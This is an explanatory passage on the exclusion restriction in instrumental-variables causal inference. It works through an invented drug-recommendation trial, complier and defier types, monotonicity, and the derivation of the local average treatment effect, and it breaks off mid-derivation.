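# The exclusion restriction: assuming that a recommendation affects outcomes only through uptake

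## Recommendation, uptake and outcome

The exclusion restriction is an assumption that statisticians, economists and decision analysts make when they study a treatment that people can decline. A doctor's advice, an invitation to a training course or a draft lottery number leads some people to take the treatment (the drug, the course or military service) and does not change what others do. Under the exclusion restriction, the advice, invitation or number can affect how a person fares only by changing whether that person takes the treatment. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) gives the standard statement of the assumption.

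In the simplest case, a physician recommends for or against a drug. The patient then takes it or does not, and later recovers or does not. No step determines the next, because some patients skip a drug that was recommended or take one they were advised against, and some recover without the drug while others take it and stay ill. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, a 1995 paper by Heckerman and Shachter that derives the notion of cause from decision theory, uses this case to introduce its central definition.

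Three variables describe the trial. The assignment is the physician's recommendation, which statisticians write as Z, with Z = 1 for "take the drug" and Z = 0 for "don't take it". Economists call it the instrument. Uptake, D, is 1 if the patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient is cured and 0 otherwise. The decision-analytic papers write r for the recommendation and t for uptake. All patients with the same assignment form an arm of the trial, whether or not they take the drug.

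### What would have happened

Measuring the effect of a drug on one patient requires comparing two courses of events, but the patient lives through only one of them. Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes, written Y(z,d), where Y(z,d) is the outcome a person would have under assignment z and uptake d. The textbook by Imbens and Rubin explains that they are called "potential" because only one of them will ever occur. Each patient has four potential outcomes, Y(1,1), Y(1,0), Y(0,1) and Y(0,0). Each also has two potential uptakes, D(1) if advised to take the drug and D(0) if advised against it. Suppose a patient is advised to take the drug, takes it and recovers. The physician learns that D(1) = 1 and, with recovery coded as 1, that Y(1,1) = 1. The physician can never learn what the patient would have done on the opposite advice, or the other three potential outcomes.

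According to *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2024), Jerzy Neyman wrote of the "potential yields" of farm plots in 1923, and Rubin extended this idea of potential outcomes in the 1970s from randomised experiments to studies without randomisation.

Writing Y(z,d) with only two arguments already assumes that one patient's advice and uptake don't affect another patient's outcome. Statisticians usually call this assumption of no interference the "stable unit treatment value assumption". Without it, the outcome of each patient in a trial of 200 could depend on the advice given to all 200, and there are 2 to the power of 200 possible patterns of advice alone. The assumption is easy to accept for a drug against a disease that does not spread, but harder for a vaccine, since my neighbour's jab may protect me. It is often hard to accept in economics too. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental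 Variables*, gives the example of people who choose between hunting and fishing, where one successful hunter leaves fewer animals for the rest. He also cites a job-training experiment by Crépon, Duflo and co-workers, who varied the scale of the programme across labour markets and found that its average effect changed substantially with scale.

A trial of advice also needs random assignment. A coin or a random-number table, rather than the physician's judgement, determines which recommendation each patient hears. This makes Z jointly independent of D(0), D(1), Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1). Apart from chance differences, the two arms then contain the same mix of people, including the same share who would take the drug if urged to and the same share who would get well untreated. Z is independent of what people *would* do, but not of what they actually do. Patients still decide whether to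 take the drug, and the trial would be pointless if uptake didn't differ between the arms. Random assignment also doesn't guarantee that the exclusion restriction holds, a point that Imbens and Angrist (1994) make about random assignment in general in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*.

### A worked trial

The table gives the results of an invented trial in which coin flips assigned 100 patients to each arm. Later sections use the same counts.

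| | Advised to take the drug (Z = 1) | Advised against it (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Took the drug | 70 | 20 |
| of whom cured | 53 (76%) | 18 (90%) |
| Did not take it | 30 | 80 |
| of whom cured | 6 (20%) | 26 (32.5%) |
| Cured, whole arm | 59 | 44 |

In a real trial of this size, the gap between 59 and 44 cures would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way due to chance. To keep the logic clear, the discussion treats the counts as if they came from a trial so large that chance had averaged out.

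The safest comparison is between the two arms as randomly assigned. Of the 100 patients advised to take the drug, 59 recovered, compared with 44 of the 100 advised against it. Advising patients to take the drug rather than advising them against it therefore raised the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of assignment, whatever people then do. Seventy patients took the drug in the first arm and 20 in the second, so the advice raised uptake by 50 points. Both figures require only random assignment and no interference, so neither depends on the exclusion restriction. If the physician's encouragement cheered some patients into recovery without any help from the drug, the 15 points would correctly include that benefit, because the advice caused it.

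A clinic choosing which advice to give routinely to patients like these can use the 15-point figure directly. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, a review of trials that randomise an offer and then let people refuse, argue that for outreach programmes refusal is part of what the researcher should measure. A programme does no good if nobody accepts it, however well it would work for people who did. But the 15 points are a poor guide to the drug's effect, because the average includes patients whose behaviour the advice did not change. If few people change course on advice, even a drug with a large effect will show a small intention-to-treat effect. The exclusion restriction, with one further assumption, lets a researcher use the 15 and the 50 to estimate the effect of the drug itself.

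### Two comparisons that mislead

An as-treated comparison ignores which arm patients were assigned to and compares those who took the drug with those who did not. Across both arms, 71 of the 90 patients who took it recovered (79 per cent), compared with 32 of the 110 who did not take it (29 per cent). The gap of about 50 points is more than three times the intention-to-treat effect.

The trouble is that the coin did not sort patients into takers and non-takers. They sorted themselves. Angrist and Imbens (1991), in *Sources of Identifying Information in Evaluation Models*, split a gap of this kind into two parts:

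gap = (average effect of the treatment on those who took it) + (selection effect)

The selection effect is the difference in outcomes between takers and non-takers that would have remained had nobody taken the treatment. If about 26 of the 90 takers would have recovered without the drug, their untreated cure rate would match the non-takers' 29 per cent, the selection effect would be zero, and the drug would account for the whole 50-point gap. If 45 of them would have recovered anyway, the drug added 26 cures among 90 people, or 29 points, and the other 21 points arose because the takers were more likely to recover in the first place. The trial has no count of takers who would have recovered without the drug, so the gap alone is not enough to tell which case is true.

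The table does give a reason for caution, though. Among the 110 patients who never took the drug, 20 per cent of those advised to take it recovered, compared with 32.5 per cent of those advised not to. The drug cannot explain that difference, since neither group took it. Either the groups contain different sorts of people or the advice affects health in some way other than through uptake, and the exclusion restriction rules out only the second possibility. There is a similar difference among patients who took the drug: 76 per cent of those who took it on advice recovered, compared with 90 per cent of those who took it against advice. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a conference paper by Heckerman and Shachter also from 1995, suggests one way such a pattern could arise: a gene might influence both how people react to recommendations and how they react to treatment.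 Simpler explanations are also possible. Perhaps the frailest patients fear side effects and refuse the drug whatever the advice, while those who insist on taking it have some reason to expect that it suits them.

A more careful analyst might make a per-protocol comparison, keeping only the patients who followed the recommendation. Of the 70 who took the drug as advised, 53 recovered (76 per cent), and of the 80 who abstained as advised, 26 recovered (32.5 per cent). The gap is now about 43 percentage points. This comparison looks sound because every patient in it received the treatment chosen by the coin toss.

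The analyst, however, removed different kinds of patients from the two arms. The 30 refusers removed from the first arm had a cure rate of 20 per cent, so excluding them raises that arm's rate from 59 to 76 per cent. The 20 patients removed from the second arm, who took the drug anyway, had a cure rate of 90 per cent, so excluding them lowers that arm's rate from 44 to 32.5 per cent. Both deletions widen the gap. The coin toss made the full arms alike, but it does not ensure that the remaining patients are alike. A patient determined to take the drug regardless of advice counts as obedient in the first arm and disobedient in the second, so the toss determines whether the analyst keeps or discards that patient.

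So both comparisons are between people who made different choices. Neither 50 nor 43 is the average effect of the drug on any group of patients, except by coincidence.

### Where the framework came from

Economists ran into self-selection early, because the people and firms they study choose almost everything that happens to them. In his Nobel lecture, Imbens (2024) contrasts this focus on choice, which came from studying markets, with the focus on chance in statistics, which came from the randomised trials of Ronald Fisher and Neyman. From the 1920s, Philip Wright, Henry Schultz and others tried to estimate how supply and demand respond to price, for goods that ranged from herring to butter (Angrist and Krueger, *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*). Recorded prices and quantities depend on both the supply and demand curves, so a line fitted through them need not match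 either. The solution was to find an instrument, a variable that shifts one curve but not the other. Storms at sea, for instance, reduce the supply of fish without changing how much buyers want at a given price, so economists can use them to estimate the demand curve. The assumption that storms do not affect demand is an exclusion restriction in its older economic form.

Medical researchers arrived at the same structure because of a practical problem. Doctors disliked telling patients that they could not say which treatment was better, and recruitment to trials suffered. In *A new design for randomized clinical trials* (1979), Marvin Zelen proposed randomising patients before seeking their consent. One group receives the standard treatment. Patients in the other group are told about the experimental treatment and may accept or decline it. The analysis then compares everyone in the two groups,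 including those who declined. Zelen warned that if few patients accept, the plan may be useless for judging the new treatment. His later name for the method, in *Randomized consent designs for clinical trials* (1990), did not replace the term "encouragement design", which fits the physician's recommendation rather better.

The two lines of work came together in the 1990s. In a short paper in *Econometrica* in March 1994, Imbens and Angrist described instruments in terms of potential outcomes. One of their three examples is a randomised trial in which some patients do not comply with their assignment. Girard and Guyonvarch note that potential outcomes were then uncommon in economics. The work brought Angrist and Imbens the Nobel Prize in 2021.

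The fuller treatment with Rubin took longer to reach print. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin issued it as a National Bureau of Economic Research technical working paper in June 1993, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published it in June 1996. Other researchers used it in the meantime. Heckerman and Shachter's 1995 journal paper lists it as "in press" and credits it as the source of the physician example, though their conference paper traces the example to a 1978 article by Rubin.

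## The four ways a person can respond to a recommendation

A patient's two potential uptakes, D(0) and D(1), can each be 0 or 1, so there are four possible pairs, and each has a name.

| Type | D(0), advised against it | D(1), advised to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | 0 (does not take it) | 1 (takes it) |
| Defier | 1 (takes it) | 0 (does not take it) |
| Always-taker | 1 (takes it) | 1 (takes it) |
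| Never-taker | 0 (does not take it) | 0 (does not take it) |

The names describe only what a person would do under each recommendation. Never-takers may fear side effects, lack the money or keep forgetting, and the drug might cure them or make them worse. "Defier" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A patient who turns down a recommended drug is a defier only if they would have taken it if advised not to, which is much more unusual.

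*Counting Defiers* (Kowalski, 2019) credits this vocabulary to Balke and Pearl's 1993 technical report, *Nonparametric Bounds on Causal Effects from Partial Compliance Data*, and to the 1996 paper by Angrist and colleagues. The 1996 paper also first circulated in 1993, so the dates don't show who used the words first.

### Which types the counts can separate

The physician sees the advice and what the patient did next, but not the patient's type, so each of the four groups in the worked trial could contain two types.

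| Observed group | Patients | Types it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Advised to take it, took it | 70 | Compliers, always-takers |
| Advised to take it, did not | 30 | Never-takers, defiers |
| Advised against it, took it | 20 | Always-takers, defiers |
| Advised against it, did not | 80 | Never-takers, compliers |

Each of the 70 patients who took the drug as advised is either a complier, who would not have taken it if advised against it, or an always-taker, who would have taken it anyway. Giving a patient the opposite advice next month would not show which she is, because by then she would already have had the drug. The types of the 80 patients who abstained as advised cannot be determined either. The physician therefore cannot identify any individual patient as a complier, a limitation that critics of the framework have emphasized.

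Researchers can find the share of patients of each type more easily than they can find an individual patient's type, provided they assume monotonicity. This means that there are no defiers, so D(1) is at least as large as D(0) for every patient. Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that some such condition is needed because a valid instrument alone does not identify any meaningful average effect of the treatment. Their condition was that the assignment moves everyone's uptake in the same direction, if it moves it at all. This would also allow a population with defiers and no compliers, but because advice raises uptake overall here, the condition rules out defiers.

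Once defiers are ruled out, two of the four groups contain a single type. The 20 patients who took the drug against advice must all be always-takers, and the 30 who refused it despite being advised to take it must all be never-takers. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of types, apart from chance, so always-takers make up 20 per cent of all the patients and never-takers 30 per cent. The remaining 50 per cent are compliers, which matches the 50-point effect of the advice on uptake because compliers are the only patients whose uptake the advice changes. About 50 of the 70 patients who took the drug on advice are therefore compliers, though nobody can tell which ones. This arithmetic does not use the exclusion restriction, because it concerns only who takes the drug and not who recovers.

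Without monotonicity, the uptake figures no longer determine the share of each type. Suppose that x per cent of patients are defiers. The 20 per cent who take the drug against advice include these defiers, so always-takers make up 20 − x per cent of patients. The 30 per cent who refuse it when advised to take it also include them, so never-takers make up 30 − x per cent. Compliers make up the remaining 50 + x per cent.

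| Share of patients | No defiers | 5% defiers | 20% defiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Defiers | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Always-takers | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Never-takers | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Uptake when advised to take it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Uptake when advised against it | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All three columns fit the trial equally well. In each, compliers outnumber defiers by 50 percentage points, and the uptake gap measures only this difference. The two uptake rates allow any share of defiers from 0 to 20 per cent. The share can't be higher because only 20 per cent of patients advised against the drug took it.

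### The same person under a different assignment

D(0) and D(1) are a person's responses to two particular messages, so changing either message can change the person's type. The types are therefore not fixed traits of character. A patient who would ignore a letter about the drug but would take it if paid £500 is a never-taker in a trial of letters and a complier in a trial of payments. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, makes the same point about encouraging people by phone call or with money.

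A patient's type depends just as much on what the comparison arm is told. Some patients might take the drug unless a doctor tells them not to. They are compliers in the worked trial, where the control arm is advised against the drug, but would be always-takers if the control arm heard no advice. The 50 per cent figure therefore describes how these patients respond to this physician's advice to take the drug compared with advice to avoid it. Another clinic using a different script might find 20 or 80 per cent.

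Restricting access to the drug has a larger effect on the types. Suppose the pharmacy refuses to dispense it to anyone in the arm advised against it. D(0) is 0 for everybody, so there can be no always-takers or defiers, and monotonicity holds by design. If 70 of the 100 patients in the other arm still take the drug, all 70 are compliers, and this time the physician can identify them. The trial now has 70 per cent compliers and 30 per cent never-takers, although the patients are the same. Former always-takers become compliers because the pharmacy stops them in one arm, and former defiers become never-takers. Zelen's design comes close to this case when patients in the standard-treatment group have no other way to get the new treatment.

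Even then, we can't tell which of the hundred people in the control arm are compliers, because none of them received the treatment. EGAP describes one way to identify them, used in a study by Alan Gerber and co-authors. One group got an automated phone call urging them to vote, and a comparison group got an automated call urging them to recycle. The treatment was hearing the voting message, so the compliers were the people who answered the phone, and the researchers could see who answered in both groups. They could then compare turnout among only those who answered. The method assumes that the content of the call doesn't affect who answers it, which seems reasonable for a recorded message from an unknown number.

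The four types also assume that people either take a treatment or don't. Suppose a patient would take half the pills if advised to take them and none otherwise. This patient is a complier if the researcher counts any pill as uptake, but a never-taker if only the full course counts. In the second case, the patient is recorded as untreated despite taking half the course because of the advice. If uptake can be none, half or all, there are three possible responses to each recommendation, and so nine types instead of four. Assuming that advice never lowers the dose still leaves six. Partial uptake is common in real trials, for example when trainees attend two sessions of a three-session course. EGAP warns that the standard instrumental-variables calculation is biased in such cases, and reports that researchers have turned to Bayesian models instead.

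### When defiers are plausible

For many assignments, it is hard to think of a reason why anyone would be a defier. One American experiment sent a random set of physicians a letter encouraging flu shots for at-risk patients. A defier there would be a patient who gets a flu shot if and only if their physician does not receive the letter.

Other assignments give people reasons to move in opposite directions. De Chaisemartin (2017) gives several examples in *Tolerating defiance?*. One concerns studies that use the random assignment of judges to estimate the effects of prison. The treatment is being jailed, and the assignment is to a stricter judge. Suppose one judge considers only the severity of the offence, while another is softer on poor defendants and harder on rich ones. If most defendants are poor, the second judge is more lenient on average. A rich defendant who would go to prison under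 the more lenient judge but go free under the stricter one is a defier. This can happen without the defendant being contrary, because "strict" describes a judge's average over cases, and the two judges rank the cases differently.

Payments can also produce defiers. Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez paid a random group of employees to attend an information meeting about a retirement plan. De Chaisemartin points to psychological evidence that money can crowd out people's own motives, so someone who would have gone out of interest might stay away if paid to go. His best evidence comes from daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres began to fine them for it.

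The most studied case is family size. American parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Angrist and William Evans used this in 1998 to estimate how a third child affects mothers' work, with the sex mix of the first two children as the assignment and a third child as the treatment. Compliers here are parents who want at least one boy and one girl. A couple who want two sons would be defiers, because they would stop after two boys but carry on after a boy and a girl. There is evidence that American fathers prefer boys. Kowalski suggests that parents who would like a big family but dread having three sons could also be defiers.

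If defiers exist, the usual estimate no longer describes compliers as a group, as the next section explains. De Chaisemartin shows that it still describes some compliers under a weaker condition than having no defiers: some subgroup of compliers must be as numerous as the defiers and have the same average treatment effect. In the mix with 55 per cent compliers and 5 per cent defiers, a subgroup of compliers making up 5 per cent of the mix would cancel out the defiers, and the estimate would apply to the remaining compliers, who make up 50 per cent. De Chaisemartin finds this condition believable for family size, because a preference for sons or daughters, rather than the effect of a third child on the mother's job, determines who complies and who defies. Picchetti (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence*, finds that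 without de Chaisemartin's limit on how far the effects on defiers may differ, the 1998 study's conclusion about mothers' work holds only if departures from monotonicity and random assignment are very small.

It is uncertain how common such cases are. In *Counting Defiers*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) used language models to read 2,080 papers linked to randomised trials from the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab. More than 60 per cent described some mechanism that could produce defiers. Such a mechanism may produce hardly any, but the finding suggests that researchers should argue for monotonicity case by case.

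### Attempts to count them

In a 2019 paper, Kowalski tried to estimate the number of defiers in the family-size data, which cover 394,840 mothers. About 43 per cent of mothers whose first two children were the same sex had a third child, compared with 37 per cent of the others. Under monotonicity, the 6-point gap means that 6 per cent of the mothers are compliers. Kowalski dropped that assumption and looked for the mix of types that chance had split most evenly between the two groups. This gave an estimate of 25 per cent compliers and 19 per cent defiers, which would mean that the sex of the first two children determined whether 44 per cent of mothers had a third, rather than 6 per cent.

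This estimate deserves little weight. Its standard error is about 12 percentage points, so zero defiers is well within the margin of error. The uptake rates alone are consistent with any share of defiers from 0 to 37 per cent, and the estimate lies almost exactly in the middle of that range. Every mix in the range allows an even split, apart from rounding, so the method had very little basis for choosing one mix over another. Kowalski's later papers replaced this one.

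In the current version of their paper (June 2026), Christy and Kowalski treat the people in the trial as fixed and the draw of names as the only source of chance. For every possible mix of types, they count how many draws would have produced the observed result. In their example, a doctor with six patients who smoke draws three names from a hat and offers those three a payment for quitting. Two of them quit, and so does one of the other three.

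There are 20 ways to draw three names from six. If the group consists of two always-takers (who quit either way), two compliers and two never-takers, 8 of the 20 draws give the observed result. With one always-taker, one never-taker, three compliers and one defier, 6 draws do. With four compliers and two defiers, 12 do, because there are six ways to choose two of the four compliers for the paid group and, for each of those, two ways to choose one of the two defiers. The mix with two defiers has the highest likelihood, so the doctor has some reason to worry that the payment would stop two of the six patients from quitting.

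But 12 draws against 8 is only a weak reason. The ratio is similar in the worked trial if we take its 200 patients literally. A group with 40 defiers, 140 compliers and 20 never-takers would produce the observed uptake in about 1.45 times as many assignments as a group with no defiers. A physician who put the odds at ten to one against the mix with 40 defiers before seeing the data would still put them at about seven to one against it afterward.

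Christy and Kowalski apply the method to two real experiments. In the first, researchers offered half of 612 pregnant smokers payment for quitting. Of the 306 who got the offer, 69 quit, compared with 26 of the other 306. The most likely mix is 86 compliers, 52 always-takers, 474 never-takers and no defiers, but their 95 per cent credible range is 0 to 71 defiers. In the second, 115 people answered online whether they would be organ donors. When being a donor was the default, 50 of 61 agreed, compared with 23 of 54 when they had to opt in. The most likely mix is 66 compliers, 28 always-takers, no never-takers and 21 defiers, perhaps people who resent a default as pressure. The credible range is 0 to 34 defiers. A mix without any defiers could have produced the data in 3.1 per cent of assignments, compared with 3.4 per cent for the most likely mix. The question was also hypothetical, and people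 may defy an experimenter's default more readily than a real one.

Both of these estimates leave out one type, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025) prove in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* that in large trials the most likely mix tends to have one type missing, even when all four are present. Small changes in the data can also change which type is missing. Christy and Kowalski calculate that if 36 per cent of the smokers without an offer had quit, rather than 8 per cent, and the effect had still been 14 points, the estimated share of defiers would have been 36 per cent instead of zero.

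Formal tests do no better. For a trial of 100 people with at least 5 compliers and 5 defiers, Chen and colleagues consider tests that wrongly reject monotonicity 5 per cent of the time. Averaged over similar mixes of types, such a test detects the defiers at most 5.06 per cent of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. They also construct prior beliefs about monotonicity that no trial result could shift. Christy and Kowalski reply that those priors give zero probability to many possible mixes and are very rare among all possible priors, and that weak evidence is still better than none when a doctor has to decide. This seems fair, but it helps only with the people who were in the trial. Both teams accept that if those people are a random sample from a very large population, the uptake counts carry no information about the population's defiers beyond the range that the two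 uptake rates allow, so a physician advising future patients has to defend monotonicity with knowledge of how people react to the advice.

### Sorting people by other responses

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Rubin extended the scheme from uptake to any variable measured after assignment, and called the result "principal stratification". It sorts people by the pair of values the variable would take under the two assignments. For example, the variable could be whether a patient returns for the final check-up. Some patients would return under both recommendations, some under neither, and others under only one.

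Researchers can measure recovery only among patients who come back. Comparing everyone who returned mixes different kinds of people, much as the per-protocol comparison does. If the sickest patients return only when a doctor has urged them to take the drug, the advised arm will look worse than it should. Whether a patient would return under each recommendation is fixed before the coin toss, so a comparison among patients who would return under either one is fair. As with compliers, researchers can't tell which patients these are and need further assumptions to estimate anything about them.

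In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2026) use the same vocabulary to study how a treatment works. They ask whether a treatment affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable. For example, a job programme might raise earnings only by helping people get a certificate. Their "always-takers" are people for whom the intermediate variable has the same value with or without the treatment, such as those who would earn the certificate anyway. If the programme changes the earnings of any of these people, it must also work in some other way. Kwon and Roth derive a lower bound on the fraction of always-takers whose outcomes the treatment changes.

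## What the exclusion restriction says and what it delivers

The uptake figures, together with monotonicity, tell the physician that half the patients are compliers. They don't show whether the drug helps anyone. For that the physician needs an assumption about recovery, and this is the exclusion restriction:

Y(z,d) = Y(z′,d) for every person, every uptake d and every pair of assignments z and z′

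With two kinds of advice, the exclusion restriction gives two equations for each patient. Y(1,1) = Y(0,1) means that a patient who takes the drug will fare the same whichever advice the physician gave. Y(1,0) = Y(0,0) means that this is also true of a patient who doesn't take it. The four potential outcomes therefore reduce to two, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and the drug's effect on the patient is Y(1) − Y(0). If the restriction fails, "the effect of the drug" is ambiguous, because the drug could do more for a patient if the physician advised taking it than if the physician advised against it.

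Imbens points out that in some papers on trials with non-compliance, including Zelen's of 1990, the notation makes outcomes depend on the treatment alone, which builds in the restriction without stating it. The biostatistician James Robins stated a similar assumption explicitly in 1989, writing that the assignment is "not an independent causal risk factor".

Each equation compares the same patient's outcomes under different advice. The restriction could therefore hold exactly even though patients who took the drug recovered at different rates in the two arms, because the patients who took it in one arm were a different mix of types from those who took it in the other.

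### Exclusion and random assignment

Random assignment determines which recommendation each patient hears, and it can hold whether or not the recommendation affects outcomes only through uptake, as exclusion requires. Exclusion can also hold without random assignment. Suppose a physician recommends the drug only to robust patients, and the recommendation affects nothing except whether they take it. Exclusion holds, but the arms contain different kinds of patients, so even the intention-to-treat comparison is wrong. Now suppose the physician decides by coin toss, but also tells everyone advised to take the drug to rest for a week. The intention-to-treat comparison correctly measures the effect of the whole consultation, but the analyst can't credit all of that effect to the drug.

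Both problems occur in real studies. Imbens describes research on heart attacks that used a patient's distance from a specially equipped hospital as the assignment to intensive treatment. Because where patients lived was not randomised, the researchers adjusted for distance to the nearest hospital of any kind, to avoid comparing rural patients with urban ones. The Vietnam draft lottery was randomised, but *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by Angrist, Imbens and David Card, notes that some eligible men may have left the country for a time to avoid the draft, and that their absence may have affected their later earnings, which a more careful lottery would not have prevented.

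According to Imbens, the only trials with non-compliance whose design ensures that the exclusion restriction holds are double-blind, single-dose trials with a placebo. In these trials, neither doctor nor patient knows the assignment, so neither can react to it. A trial of advice can't be blinded this way, because patients have to hear the advice.

Economics textbooks usually present the two assumptions as one. They start from an equation for the observed outcome:

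Y = β₀ + β₁D + ε

Here β₁ is the effect of the treatment, the same for everybody, and the error term ε stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The textbook condition is that the instrument Z is uncorrelated with ε. To see what this contains, suppose the advice has an effect γ of its own, and write η for all the remaining causes of recovery. Then ε = γZ + η, and

Cov(Z, ε) = γ × Var(Z) + Cov(Z, η)

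The exclusion restriction makes γ zero, which removes the first term, and random assignment removes the second. Showing that a computer drew the assignments therefore justifies only half of the textbook condition. The statistician Paul Holland, whom Imbens quotes, asked why the error should be independent of the instrument when the instrument is part of the error's definition, and his objection is right if γ isn't zero.

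Imbens and Angrist also merged the exclusion restriction with the independence assumption in 1994. They required Z to be independent of Y(0), Y(1) and the potential uptakes. Because they wrote outcomes without a z, any direct effect of the assignment would appear as a dependence between Z and the outcomes, which is why they warned that randomising Z does not guarantee the condition. Imbens later acknowledged that this formulation makes the role of randomisation less clear. Angrist and colleagues separated the two assumptions in 1996 by using the notation Y(z,d).

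### What it means for each type

The restriction has different consequences for the four types, because advice changes uptake for only two of them.

| Type | Outcome if advised against it | Outcome if advised to take it | Under the exclusion restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Y(0,1) | Y(1,1) | The two are equal |
| Never-taker | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | The two are equal |
| Complier | Y(0,0) | Y(1,1) | Any difference is the effect of taking the drug |
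| Defier | Y(0,1) | Y(1,0) | Any difference is the effect of going without the drug |

Under the exclusion restriction, assignment does not affect the outcomes of always-takers or never-takers. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) applies the same restriction to treatments with several levels, where it covers anyone who would end up at the same level under both assignments. A patient who would take half the pills whatever the doctor said must have the same outcome under either recommendation.

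For compliers, the restriction gives the treatment all the credit for what the assignment does. A complier's outcome changes from Y(0,0) to Y(1,1), and this change has two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the drug on a patient advised to take it. The second is the effect of the advice on a patient who doesn't take the drug, and the exclusion restriction assumes it is zero. This second effect is odd because it depends on Y(1,0), the outcome of a complier who is advised to take the drug but doesn't, and compliers by definition take the drug when advised to. We have to imagine something outside the trial preventing them, such as the pharmacy running out. For always-takers and never-takers, the restriction compares two outcomes that the coin toss could produce.

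*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) treats the equalities for never-takers and always-takers as the key components of the assumption. They are enough for the ratio of the two intention-to-treat effects to equal the effect of *assignment* on compliers. Interpreting that as an effect of the *treatment* requires the restriction to hold for compliers too.

### Deriving the complier effect

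The derivation starts from the difference in recovery between the arms. Random assignment makes this equal to the average effect of the advice over all patients:

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[Y(1,D(1)) − Y(0,D(0))]

Every patient belongs to one of the four types, so the average is a sum of four terms, each the share of a type multiplied by the average effect of the advice on it:

P(complier) × E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | complier]

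\+ P(always-taker) × E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | always-taker]

\+ P(never-taker) × E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | never-taker]

\+ P(defier) × E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) | defier]

The exclusion restriction for always-takers and never-takers makes the second and third terms zero. Monotonicity makes P(defier) zero, so the fourth term goes too. Only the compliers' term is left:

effect of advice on recovery = P(complier) × E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | complier]

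Advice changes uptake only among compliers, by one each, so its effect on uptake is P(complier). Provided there are some compliers, dividing gives

(effect of advice on recovery) / (effect of advice on uptake) = E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | complier]

So far this is the average effect of the advice on compliers. The exclusion restriction for compliers lets us replace Y(1,1) with Y(1) and Y(0,0) with Y(0), so the right-hand side becomes E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]. This is the complier effect, which Imbens and Angrist called the local average treatment effect.

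In the worked trial, the ratio is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30, so the drug raised compliers' recovery rate by 30 percentage points. The two misleading comparisons gave 50 and 43 points.

The same answer follows from the trial's counts. About 20 of the 70 patients who took the drug as advised are always-takers. In the other arm, 18 of the 20 always-takers recovered, so by the exclusion restriction 18 recovered in this arm too. That leaves 50 compliers, of whom 53 − 18 = 35 recovered. Similarly, 6 of the 30 never-takers recovered in the arm advised to take the drug, so 6 of 30 did in the other arm. That leaves 50 compliers in the other arm, of whom 26 − 6 = 20 recovered.

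| Cured | Advised to take the drug | Advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Never-takers | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Compliers | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Whole arm | 59 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

The table also shows why the other two comparisons came out too high. Both included always-takers, 90 per cent of whom recovered, in the treated group and never-takers, only 20 per cent of whom recovered, in the untreated group.

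A small change to the story separates the two parts of the assumption. Suppose the advice to take the drug also reassures patients, so that 25 of the 50 compliers would have recovered if they had heard the advice but been unable to get the drug. Five of the 15 extra cures then come from the reassurance and ten from the drug, so the drug's effect on compliers who hear the advice is 20 percentage points. The ratio is still 30 points, which is still the correct effect of the advice on compliers. Every count in the trial would be the same, because every complier who heard the advice took the drug.

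Using data on 2,861 patients from the flu-letter experiment, Imbens estimates that the letters raised the vaccinated share by 11.9 percentage points, from about 19 to 31 per cent, and lowered the share hospitalised for flu-related reasons by 1.5 points. The ratio is −0.125, so vaccination would have cut hospitalisation among compliers by 12.5 points, but the standard error is 9 points, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Dividing by a complier share of about 12 per cent multiplies the 1.5-point estimate by more than eight and its standard error by about as much. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the experiment randomised physicians but the calculation treats their patients as if each had been randomised separately.

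Economists used the same ratio to study supply and demand long before the term "compliers" was introduced. Imbens applies it to Kathryn Graddy's data on one dealer's whiting sales at New York's Fulton fish market over 111 days, using storms at sea as the instrument. On stormy days the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher than on fair days, and the logarithm of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower. Dividing the quantity difference by the price difference gives a demand slope of about −1.1, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces the quantity demanded by about 1.1 per cent. A line fitted through all the days, ignoring the weather, has a slope of only −0.54.

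Imbens and Angrist proved their theorem for any two values of an assignment, so it applies to a lottery with many numbers. Comparing a low draft number with a high one gives the average effect of military service on men who would have served with the low number but not with the high one. Other pairs of numbers have different compliers. Imbens and Angrist also showed that, when uptake rises or falls steadily with the assignment, the usual estimate from all the numbers together is a weighted average of these effects, with no negative weights.

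### What defiers do to the ratio

If the exclusion restriction holds but monotonicity doesn't, the defiers' term stays in the sum. Advice to take the drug makes a defier go without it, so the advice changes her outcome by the drug's effect with the sign reversed. Write C for the average effect of the drug on compliers and F for its average effect on defiers. Then:

effect of advice on recovery = P(complier) × C − P(defier) × F

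effect of advice on uptake = P(complier) − P(defier)

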